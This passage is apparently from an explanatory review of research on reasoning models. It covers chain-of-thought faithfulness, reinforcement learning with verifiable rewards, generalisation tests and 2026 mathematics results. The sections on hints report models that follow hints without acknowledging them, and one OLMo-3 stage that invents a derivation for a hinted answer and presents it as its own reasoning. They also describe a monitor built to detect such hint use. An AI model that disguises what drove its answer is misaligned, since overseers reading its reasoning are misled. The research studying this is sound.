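The model learned to use the dots only when half of its training examples showed the sums of the pairs in writing. When the researchers trained it on dots alone, it did no better than without them. Training on more natural working, where each step depends on the one before, did not help either. Dots also can't replace written steps for tasks that need a long sequence of operations, such as tracking the shuffled cups, because they give the model no results to read back.

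Large models can now benefit somewhat from filler without this special training. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that 50 dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 21.1% to 24.1% on a task that combines two facts by addition. Counting up to 50 raised Kimi K2's accuracy from 27.3% to 35.6%. The filler helped only when it came between the question and the answer. These modest gains show that the negative results of 2022 and 2023 no longer hold for every model.

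Unlike dots, ordinary chains of thought contain intermediate results. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) kept only the numbers and symbols in chains of thought, with little effect on performance. The model may therefore use the values in a solution and gain very little from the sentences around them.

### Solving mazes with the wrong working

In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues tested whether the written steps have to be relevant at all. They trained models to find a path through a maze on a 30 × 30 grid. Before giving the path, each model wrote a log of a search by A\*, a standard algorithm that explores the most promising squares first. A program could check every line of the log, which is impossible for ordinary prose.

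The researchers trained some models on correct logs and others on *swapped* logs, which came from other mazes. The paths in the training data were always correct. The table shows how often the models found a valid path, first in mazes like those in training and then in mazes with longer corridors.

| Training data | Small model, similar mazes | Small model, long corridors | Qwen3-8B, similar mazes | Qwen3-8B, long corridors |
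|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 10.0% | 0.0% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| Correct logs and paths | 79.9% | 54.0% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Swapped logs and paths | 83.3% | 52.6% | 98.0% | 76.6% |

The small models, with about 380 million parameters, started from random values and were trained only on mazes. They did as well when trained on irrelevant logs as on correct ones, and far better than when trained without logs. The model trained on irrelevant logs never wrote a log that was valid for the maze it was solving, so its logs could not show how it had found the path.

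Reinforcement learning did not reliably make the logs valid. In a model trained on correct logs for another type of maze, GRPO raised accuracy on one test from 40.8% to 63.7%, but the share of the model's correct answers that had a valid log fell from 89.0% to 52.1%.

The results for Qwen3-8B are a reason for caution in applying this finding to larger models. Qwen3-8B had already learned from a large body of text, and the researchers fine-tuned it with logs written in English. Swapped logs did not improve on training with paths alone for four of the five types of maze, and correct logs did much better in the long corridors, though Valmeekam and colleagues consider the findings largely consistent with those for the small models. The small-model results show that a model can benefit from steps with no relevant meaning, but they don't establish that the steps of a large language model are meaningless,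 and Valmeekam and colleagues do not claim this.

### Evidence from inside the network

Researchers can also examine the network itself to see how it reached an answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the computation estimated the rough size of the sum, while another worked out that the last digit was 5. When the researchers asked how it had reached 95, the model described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

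The model's description was a sound way to add the numbers, but it did not match the method the researchers had found. The model gave this description after its answer, so the example is weaker evidence about steps written before an answer. A comment on Anthropic's post about the research, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, describes a more relevant case, a mathematics example in which the model first settled on the number the calculation should reach and then found steps that led to it.

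Other experiments have found steps that help produce the answer. In controlled arithmetic tasks published in 2026, models had not worked out the answer by the time they finished reading the question, but computed the intermediate results while writing the chain of thought. Chen, Plaat and van Stein copied some of the internal features that were active during step-by-step reasoning into runs without it. This made the answer significantly more probable in a model with 2.8 billion parameters, but had no reliable effect in one with 70 million.

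### When the model needs the steps

Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) argue that these mixed results follow a pattern. As Dhoot and colleagues explain the argument, a chain of thought can justify an answer the model already has, in which case it need not include the real reason for that answer. But if the model cannot find the answer in a single pass through the network, it has to write down some of the computation, where a reader can see it.

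METR tested a similar idea in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (August 2025). It gave three models mathematics problems they could not solve and clues to the answers. Some clues stated the answer, while others required work, such as one that gave it as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002.

METR used two standards of faithfulness. The strict one requires the model to acknowledge the clue. The relaxed one also accepts a chain of thought that shows every major step from the clue to the answer. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", and the model writes that it dreamt of multiplying 8 by 2, adds 7 to the result and answers 23. The reasoning fails the strict standard because it credits an invented dream instead of the clue, but it passes the relaxed one.

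The models often failed the strict standard, even with complex clues. Under the relaxed standard, METR found only three doubtful cases in 21,272 runs where the model needed a chain of thought to use the clue. METR also built an automatic detector that was given the chain of thought but not the clue. It correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and 96.2% of those that did not.

That false alarm rate matters when the behaviour is rare. If 100 runs in 10,000 use a clue, the detector will catch about 99 of them but also flag about 376 runs that don't use one, so only about one alert in five will be correct. METR also used an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, which may have made them mention the clues more often than usual.

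### Results for models of 2026

Dhoot and colleagues repeated the experiment by Emmons and colleagues on eleven models from six families. Each model answered 60 graduate-level science questions that it could usually get right without help. Simple hints stated a wrong answer, while complex ones gave a rule from which the model had to calculate it. The researchers measured how often a model followed a hint without mentioning it, then subtracted how often it chose the same wrong option with no hint.

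With simple hints, this measure ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120B to 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, it fell close to zero for most models and to 5 points for GPT-5.5. Qwen3.5-122B had the highest figure for complex hints, 17 points, but its complex hints were of a different type. Claude Opus 4.8 often followed complex hints too, but almost always mentioned them.

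These results support the argument but leave an important gap, because the experiment cannot separate two explanations for why a model might avoid a complex hint. The model may be unable to work out the hint silently, or it may be less inclined to use a hint once it has to reason about it openly.

Models also differ in how hard a task must be before they need written steps. To measure this, the researchers compared how accurately each model worked out a hint with and without a chain of thought. For hints based on multiplying large numbers, the difference was 44 to 56 percentage points for GPT-5.5 but at most 12 for Claude Opus 4.8. A task that forces one model to show its work may therefore not force another to do so, and a more capable successor may need fewer written steps.

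Models usually mentioned the hint even when they could have worked it out silently. This helps anyone who reads their reasoning, but it depends on habits from training, which can change. The researchers studied four training stages of OLMo-3, a model with public checkpoints. After fine-tuning on examples, the model followed simple hints most often but was also the most open about it, often writing that it was giving in to the hint. After the next stage, which trained it on preferences between responses, it followed fewer hints, but when it did follow one, it tended to construct a derivation of the hinted answer and present it as its own. Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards reduced hint-following further without making the model more open. This case study covers one model family, so other training methods may have different effects.

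### What an expert's mark certifies

When an expert marks a step correct, they confirm that the written step is right, but not how the model produced it. Whether that is enough depends on what the reader wants from the solution. A mathematician can use a valid proof without knowing what happened inside the network, because the proof is valid however the model found it.

In other work, what led the model to its answer also matters. Suppose a referral letter suggests a diagnosis, and a model agrees, citing accurate statements about the patient's symptoms. A doctor marks every step correct. If the model just followed the letter, its agreement is not a second opinion, and it might have agreed as readily with a wrong suggestion. The doctor cannot discover this by reading the steps more carefully.

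A process reward model trained on the doctor's marks has the same limitation. It gives high scores to steps the doctor would mark as correct, whether or not those steps determine the answer.

Developers can test separately what caused the answer. In the medical example, they could remove or replace the suggestion in the letter and run the case again. They could also change a step that the doctor had approved and see whether the diagnosis changes. Such tests need little expert time, and *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* puts the cost of its own tests at one or two dollars per model and task.

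*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and Arcuschin, 2026) recommends that anyone who uses a chain of thought to explain a model's decision should test its faithfulness and report the result. In the paper's analysis of 1,000 recent papers, about 22% relied on chains of thought in a way that would fail if the reasoning were unfaithful. The tests cannot replace the expert, who still has to notice when a step is wrong. In the TV problem, they would show only that the altered step determined the answer.

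## Does the training add new ability or bring out what the model already had?

In published tests, the training mostly brings out ability that the model already had. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards attempts that pass an automatic check, makes a model much better at problems it could already solve occasionally. It can also enable a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, but the clearest cases involve tasks slightly harder than those the model had already learned.

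### What pass@*k* measures

Pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, then

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

Suppose a base model (the model before reinforcement learning) solves a problem in 2% of attempts. The chance that it succeeds at least once in 256 attempts is 1 − 0.98^256, or about 99.4%. Training that raises the success rate from 2% to 80% makes the model far more reliable on a problem it could already solve.

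To reduce noise, researchers usually have the model make more than *k* attempts. If *c* of *n* attempts are correct, they estimate pass@*k* as 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. With 2 correct attempts out of 10, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%.

A trained model can solve more problems than its base model when each gets one attempt per problem, but fewer when each gets many attempts. Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves each 2% of the time. After training, the model solves one 80% of the time and never solves the other.

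| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 40% |
| 35 | 51% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.4% | 50% |

A high pass@256 is little use to someone who cannot tell which of the 256 answers is right. Researchers use pass@256 to find out which problems a model can solve at all.

### Base models catch up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The mathematics models came from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families and had 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models generally overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

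Longer training widened the gap in one experiment. The table shows the results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on olympiad-level problems that were not in its RLVR training set.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The same base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME at least once. A version that other researchers had trained with RLVR solved 19, all among those 23. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model choose good solutions more often but does not give it fundamentally new ones.

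Training did not always reduce coverage, however. When the researchers trained the same base model with six different algorithms, all six versions scored slightly higher than the base model on 500 MATH problems at 256 attempts (96.4% to 97.4%, compared with 96.2%).

Distillation gave a different result. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's solutions scored well above its base model, however many attempts each was given. A model can learn from a written solution how to solve a problem it never solves by itself, but RLVR gives it nothing to learn from if every attempt fails. But R1 was itself trained with reinforcement learning, so this comparison does not show where R1's ability came from.

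### Lucky guesses, short training and narrow tasks

One objection is that base models may catch up by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of finding the right one in 1,024 attempts. To check this, Yue and colleagues read solutions to the problems that the models rarely got right. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. The programming results are also hard to explain by guessing, because the code had to pass a set of tests.

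These checks covered few problems. Other researchers have reported that RLVR does extend what a model can solve. They counted a mathematics attempt as correct only if both its answer and its reasoning were right.

Liu and colleagues challenged the conclusion in another way in 2025, arguing that base models keep up with RLVR-trained models only in areas they already know well, such as mathematics, and that RLVR can add more elsewhere. Their method, ProRL, trains a model for longer and on more varied tasks. It periodically replaces the reference model so that the penalty for drifting from that model does not hold back further learning.

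In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tested the ProRL models with up to 16,384 attempts per question and compared each with its starting point, a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. Some of these researchers work at NVIDIA, which developed ProRL. The results below are for the second version of ProRL.

| Which model solved the question at least once | Questions |
|---|---|
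| Both | 2,388 |
| Only the ProRL model | 48 |
| Only the starting model | 175 |
| Neither | 793 |

ProRL made the model much better at some tasks that it could already solve given enough attempts. On a hard graph-colouring task, the success rate with one attempt rose from 12% to 96%, but the models before and after training both solved every problem within 2,048 attempts. On three other tasks, including a different graph-colouring task, the first version of ProRL still outperformed the original model at the largest number of attempts tested. On a task that involves counting animals' legs, its success rate was 28% with one attempt, compared with 4% for the original model, but with 1,024 attempts it was 30%, compared with 40%.

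Some gains and losses will be due to chance. If a model solves a question once in 4,096 attempts on average, and the same model is run twice for 4,096 attempts each, there is about a 47% chance that it will solve the question in only one of the runs. But chance would produce about as many gains as losses, so it cannot explain a difference of 175 to 48.

Guessing is a more serious problem with so many attempts. The starting model solved 93.3% of the 2024 AIME problems within 8,192 attempts, compared with 83.3% for the first ProRL model, but random guessing would score almost 100%. The losses on such problems are therefore weak evidence that training removed any ability.

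The ProRL results partly support both sides. Longer and more varied training let the model solve a few new problems, but it mainly increased how often the model solved problems it could already sometimes solve. All the models in these two studies are far smaller than R1-Zero, so comparing R1-Zero with its own base model would be a better test of what large-scale training adds.

### Models whose earlier training is known

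Researchers usually do not know everything a base model has read, so they cannot be sure that a skill is new to it. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this by training small models (100 million parameters) from scratch on artificial word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then trained them further with GRPO on problems of different lengths. They counted a solution as correct only if its steps and answer were both right, which largely rules out lucky guesses.

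| Problems in the test | Effect of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| 2 to 10 operations | Better pass@1, no gain in pass@128 |
| 11 to 14 operations | Better pass@128 after training on problems of this length |
| 15 to 20 operations | Better pass@128 after training on problems with 11 to 14 operations |

In the best case, pass@128 rose by 42%. Before reinforcement learning, the models sometimes solved problems with 11 to 14 operations, so the training had correct solutions to reward. They almost never solved problems with 17 to 20 operations, and training directly on those did not produce the same gains.

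This pattern helps explain why earlier studies disagreed. Yue and colleagues mostly tested mathematics and programming, which are already common in base models' training data, while several studies that found new abilities used unfamiliar artificial tasks. The experiment shows that the same method can produce both results, but not how often developers of large models train on problems of the right difficulty.

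Reinforcement learning also required some earlier knowledge of the subject matter. Models learned to solve longer problems set in a certain context if 1% of their earlier training data came from that context, even when all of those earlier problems were very simple. They did not learn to do so if the share was 0.1% or zero.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar argument for ordering problems by difficulty. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, all eight attempts in a group will fail more than 99.9% of the time, and the model will learn nothing from them. Practice on easier problems may raise the success rate on the hard problem enough for the model to start learning from it.

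### When random rewards work

If training mainly brings out existing ability, it might sometimes work even when the rewards contain no useful information. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this by applying GRPO to Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward. The table shows how much the model's accuracy rose on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark.

| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
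|---|---|
| Right answers | 29.1 |
| Answers that matched an incorrect label | 24.1 |
| Random choice | 21.4 |
| Answers in the required format | 13.8 |

Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to clipping, the rule that limits how far GRPO can change a token's probability in one update. Suppose a token's probability is 0.85 and the limit is 20% in either direction. If random updates push the probability below 0.68, clipping blocks further decreases but still allows increases. The upper limit would be 1.02, which a probability can't reach, so clipping never blocks increases for this token. Tokens that were already likely therefore tend to become more likely.

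One likely habit of this model was to write solutions in the style of Python code without running them. These solutions tended to be more accurate than its others, and their share rose from 65% to over 90% during training with random or otherwise uninformative rewards. The same rewards often failed to help Llama and OLMo models, which had different habits.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, proposed another explanation, *contamination*, which means that the model's training data included the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the model reproduced the rest exactly 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Neither model could do this on a newer set of problems.

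To get clean problems, the researchers generated random arithmetic expressions that took 5 or 10 steps to evaluate. Only accurate rewards led to steady improvement. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewards for wrong answers quickly destroyed the model's ability. The model trained with accurate rewards also did better than the original model's best of 16 attempts, though 16 is few by the standards of the pass@*k* studies.

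They also found that much of the apparent gain on MATH-500 came from how they had tested the model before training. It scored much lower with the official chat format than without it, and training largely made up the difference. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a method claimed to improve reasoning should at least beat the base model given a few worked examples in its prompt, which require no training.

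Contamination may not explain all of the gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) studied random rewards with training problems that its researchers believe Qwen had not seen, and *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that uninformative rewards also helped a Llama model on two kinds of task. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), which reviews the dispute, describes the cause as unsettled and notes that the gains from random rewards largely vanished on the 2025 AIME.

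*Probe with Participation Trophies* (October 2026) supports the view that training brings out ability the model already had. Researchers trained an OLMo-2 model with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, followed by a random string of tokens instead of a real problem, and assigned rewards at random. The model's accuracy on separate test problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The outcome was very different without the instruction. Neither the random strings nor the rewards contained any mathematics, so the training cannot have taught the model how to solve the problems.

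Rewards for right answers may also work largely through small changes. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) compared explanations for the gain on hard competition problems and attributed it to a few decisions that the base model would not make. If so, the base model can write most of a solution but tends to go wrong at a few important points.

### Is combining known skills a new ability?

A model may be able to perform every operation that a problem requires and still be unable to put them together. In the number game Countdown, for example, a player might have to make 22 from 3, 5 and 7. The solution, 3 × 5 + 7, uses only simple arithmetic, but the player has to find it. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) found that models trained on this game with reinforcement learning could also handle expressions with unfamiliar structures and problems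 with more numbers, though some structures remained difficult.

Researchers disagree about whether a model can learn to combine skills from reinforcement learning alone. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can build new abilities by making the model better at the parts of a task it can already solve. In *Select and Improve* (2026), however, a model that had seen examples with two linked problems learned to solve chains of three to five, while one that knew only the separate skills did not improve. *Select and Improve* notes that this result conflicts with an earlier study in which a model did learn to combine skills it already had.

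Pass@*k* cannot settle whether a combination counts as new. Suppose a task has several independent parts that must all be right, and training raises a model's success rate on each part from 30% to 95%.

| Parts in the task | Before training, 1 attempt | Before training, 256 attempts | After training, 1 attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7% | 99.9% | 86% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 0.15% | 60% |

The training has the same effect on each part of the short task and the long task, but by the usual test it brings out an existing ability on the short task and adds a new one on the long task. The test result also depends on the number of attempts. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so with enough attempts a base model would write almost any solution.

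The distinction between adding ability and bringing it out is partly a matter of degree, but it is still useful at the extremes. When random rewards raise a model's score, the model already had the ability. When a model reliably solves long problems that it almost never solved before, it has gained an ability in the ordinary sense, even if it already knew each operation, just as a person who can add and multiply still has to learn how to solve equations.

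The distinction also helps developers decide what to do next. If a model sometimes solves a problem, RLVR can make it succeed more often without anyone writing a solution. If the model never solves it, the developer may need easier practice problems or worked solutions from an expert or a stronger model. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) recommends teaching missing basic skills in an extra stage, called *mid-training*, before reinforcement learning. Zhang, Neubig and Yue found that, with the same amount of computation, adding this stage gave results 10.8% better on their hardest problems than reinforcement learning alone.

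## Do the gains carry over to changed and new problems?

Many of the gains carry over, but a model can handle one kind of change and fail at another. Reasoning models from 2024 and 2025 still made mistakes when researchers added an irrelevant detail to a school problem or made a puzzle longer. In 2026, AI systems proved research results that nobody had proved before, and software checked the most famous of those proofs. No published experiment shows how much of this success comes from training on steps or from expert feedback.

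### Three meanings of "genuine reasoning"

When people ask whether a model genuinely reasons, they usually have one of three abilities in mind. Each needs its own test.

| Ability | What the test changes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Applying a rule whatever the wording | Names, numbers and irrelevant details | GSM-Symbolic |
| Handling longer problems than those in training | The number of steps | Letter strings, Tower of Hanoi |
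| Solving problems with no known solution | The whole problem | First Proof, open conjectures |

In the cafeteria problem, a model with the first ability would do as well with 68 pears as with 23 apples, and a model with the second could keep count through two hundred lunches and deliveries. Neither model would need the third ability. A mathematician can find a new proof and still make a mistake in a long sum, so a model that fails one test may still have the ability that another test measures. All three tests measure results, and none shows whether the written steps are faithful.

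### Changed numbers and irrelevant details

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), mostly at Apple, tested whether models could still solve problems when the details changed. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times to make 50 versions of the same test. Most models scored lower on the new versions than on the original questions, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names.

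They also added sentences that contained a number but did not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. Five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. The table shows accuracy for three of the strongest models of the time.

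| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two more relevant conditions | One irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 95% | 88% | 63% |
| o1-mini | 93% | 95% | 89% | 66% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 93% | 94% | 77% |

For these models, new names and numbers made little difference. A model that gets 90% of questions right will vary by about 3 percentage points from one 100-question test to the next by chance alone, since √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03. The drops caused by irrelevant details are much too large to be chance. One possible cause is that school problems rarely contain a number that doesn't matter, so the models had learned to use every number. Pupils may have the same habit, but the researchers did not test people on these questions.

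Reasoning models released soon afterwards still had related weaknesses. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) rewrote 279 of the hardest MATH problems so that the original method no longer worked. The accuracy of o1-mini fell by about 16 percentage points, and some models applied the old method anyway. Part of the drop may come from the new problems being harder. Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, added unrelated sentences to mathematics problems, such as a remark that cats sleep for most of their lives. DeepSeek-R1 then gave wrong answers several times as often, though still rarely.

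These experiments show that the early reasoning models applied rules less consistently than their test scores suggested. The experiments are too old to show how the strongest models of late 2026 would perform.

### The "mirage" experiment

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch on strings of letters so they would know which problems were new to the models.

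The models learned two operations. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, and the other rotates the order of the letters. The first turns LAMP into YNZC, and the second turns YNZC into NZCY by moving the Y to the end. The training examples showed some combinations of the two operations with the intermediate result written out, and the researchers tested the models on combinations they had left out of the training examples.

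The models handled familiar combinations of operations almost perfectly but failed on new ones. In one test, they had seen three of the four possible pairs of operations, but got the steps and answer right for the fourth in only about 0.01% of cases. They also failed when the strings were shorter or longer than those in training, often by adding or dropping letters to reach the usual length. Fine-tuning on a small number of new examples quickly fixed the failures. Zhao and colleagues concluded that chain-of-thought reasoning reproduces patterns from the training data and fails outside them.

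Some models wrote the wrong steps but still got the right answer, because the two operations give the same result in either order. For example, moving the letters of LAMP first gives AMPL, and then replacing them gives NZCY again. A model that had learned only one order could therefore use it on a question that asked for the other and still answer correctly.

The experiment provides convincing evidence about the models it tested, but little about large ones. Training only on four-letter strings gives a network no examples of length varying, while a large language model's training data covers an enormous range of tasks, many of them in several forms and lengths. The researchers also trained their models by imitation, without reinforcement learning.

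Reinforcement learning may help gains carry over to new problems. Zhang, Neubig and Yue used it to train small models, which became better at word problems somewhat longer than those used in training.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The Tower of Hanoi lets researchers make a problem longer without changing its rules. To move *n* disks, a player moves the *n* − 1 smaller disks to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and moves the smaller ones back on top of it. If *M*(*n*) is the number of moves, then

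*M*(*n*) = 2*M*(*n* − 1) + 1, which gives *M*(*n*) = 2^*n* − 1.

Ten disks therefore need 1,023 moves.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) used this puzzle and three others to compare reasoning models with similar models that did not reason first, such as DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. On the easiest puzzles, the non-reasoning models did as well or better and wrote less. The reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, but both kinds scored zero on the hardest ones.

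Two other findings seemed to point to a deeper problem. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which the reasoning models' accuracy collapsed, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of space left. Giving them the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt did not help much.

The scoring was strict, because one wrong move made a whole solution wrong. The table uses the *p*^*n* formula to show what this means.

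| Disks | Moves | Accuracy per move for an even chance of a perfect list | Chance of a perfect list at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97.79% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 99.73% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 99.93% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 99.98% | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 99.998% | Practically 0 |

A model that gets 99.9% of moves right in the Tower of Hanoi will usually solve the puzzle with eight disks and almost never with twelve. Its score can therefore collapse suddenly even if its reasoning does not suddenly get worse. The collapse still shows that the model cannot follow a simple rule for as long as an ordinary program can.

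But a constant error rate does not explain all the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in the ten-disk puzzle, but it usually went wrong after about four moves in a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the training data contained fewer examples of the river puzzle.

### Objections to the experiment

The best-known reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) by Alex Lawsen, who listed Anthropic's Claude Opus as his co-author. Lawsen later said he had started it as a joke and that it contained mistakes, but its three main objections are worth considering.

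Models sometimes wrote that they would stop listing moves to save space, and the scoring counted this as failure. At about ten tokens per move, a 13-disk solution takes some 82,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 that the models could write, but a ten-disk solution takes only about 10,000. The output limit therefore explains failures on the largest puzzles better than it explains failures at eight or ten disks, unless the model also wrote out the moves several times in its reasoning.

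**Impossible puzzles.** In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of people have to cross in a small boat under certain restrictions. If the boat holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but the researchers had marked models wrong for not solving it. This was a clear error, though the models had also failed on smaller, solvable puzzles.

When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models wrote one correctly, which shows that they knew the rule. However, textbooks often use this program as an example, so the models may have remembered it. The program is the better answer for someone who just wants the moves, but it doesn't test whether the model can carry out a thousand steps by itself, because the computer does that part.

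*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela et al., 2025) repeated two of the tests. Given only solvable river-crossing puzzles, models solved some with more than 100 pairs. Puzzles of that size need a boat that holds at least four, so the model can repeat one routine until everyone is across, and adding pairs does not necessarily make the puzzle harder. On the Tower of Hanoi, the models still failed at around eight disks, even when they could give their moves in stages. The objections therefore hold for the river puzzle but only partly for the Tower of Hanoi.

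The length at which models fail has also changed since then, as shown by GPT-5's result on the running-total task and MAKER's solution of the 20-disk puzzle. The mid-2025 results measured the limits of particular models used in a particular way, so they are poor evidence of a permanent limit.

### Problems with unpublished solutions

A puzzle with known rules cannot test the third ability. The First Proof project comes closer to testing it, because mathematicians have answered its questions but not yet published the answers, so a model cannot have read them.

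Progress in 2026 was fast. In the first round in February, publicly available models produced confident proofs for all ten problems, but only two were correct, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. OpenAI thought five or six proofs by a model still in training were probably right, but its researchers had worked with human experts during the attempt. Later rounds did not allow human help. In June, the best system solved six or seven problems, Scientific American reported.

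The third round took place in October. It used problems whose known proofs were at most 12 pages long, and each system had 24 hours. Thirty experts graded the anonymous solutions, and a wrong proof now cost points, so a system could do better by giving no answer. First Proof (2026) reports these results for three of the five systems:

| System | Problems solved | Cost | Adequate citations |
|---|---|---|---|
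| ProofCouncil | 9 of 10 | $1,888 | 7 of 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | 7 of 10 | $36 | 4 of 10 |
| Humanize, based on the open model Kimi K3 | 0 of 10 | About $2,000 | Not given |

At least one system solved each problem. The writing was weaker than the mathematics, and a third of ProofCouncil's solutions received a negative average score for exposition.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. The problems have definite answers that a program can check, so a system does not have to write a convincing proof. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set of 43 problems in September, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. When the original set came out in July 2025, the best score was about 5%.

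### The Navier–Stokes problem

Open problems are a stronger test, because nobody knows the solution in advance. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The problem is whether a smooth flow always stays smooth under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a proof that it does not, because a fluid that starts at rest, with a smooth force acting on it, can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. This is one of the forms of the problem that the Clay Institute accepts.

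A group of about 10,000 agents running at once produced the proof about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents. GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to translate it into Lean and verify it. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Researchers directed their work, moving agents from other problems to this one and giving them a solution that the system had found to a related problem. They also passed useful ideas from each group to others.

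Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy* reports that Lean accepted the proof. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians also believe it is correct, but by late September they had learned very little from its 166 pages.

The result's independence is disputed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who were working on the same subject, accused OpenAI of accessing their data and using their ideas, which OpenAI denied, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI does not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models, but says their data could not have contained the whole solution because they had solved a related problem at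 the time, not Navier–Stokes. On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result of their own, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report that OpenAI describes 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. About 42% of the main results come with a proof in Lean. When they wrote, four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems.

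The first corrections came within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated a central argument, and it revised another fourteen, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly concerned about the results without a Lean proof, which make up more than half of the total.

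OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, so the 372 families amount to a success rate of about 9%. The true rate may be higher, because OpenAI published only results it considered significant. Sutherland wants the company to publish the problems the model failed to solve, which would show the limits of the model's ability.

OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every manuscript came from a single prompt to a single agent. If so, people steered this work much less than they did the Navier–Stokes effort. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises treating OpenAI's claim as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results.

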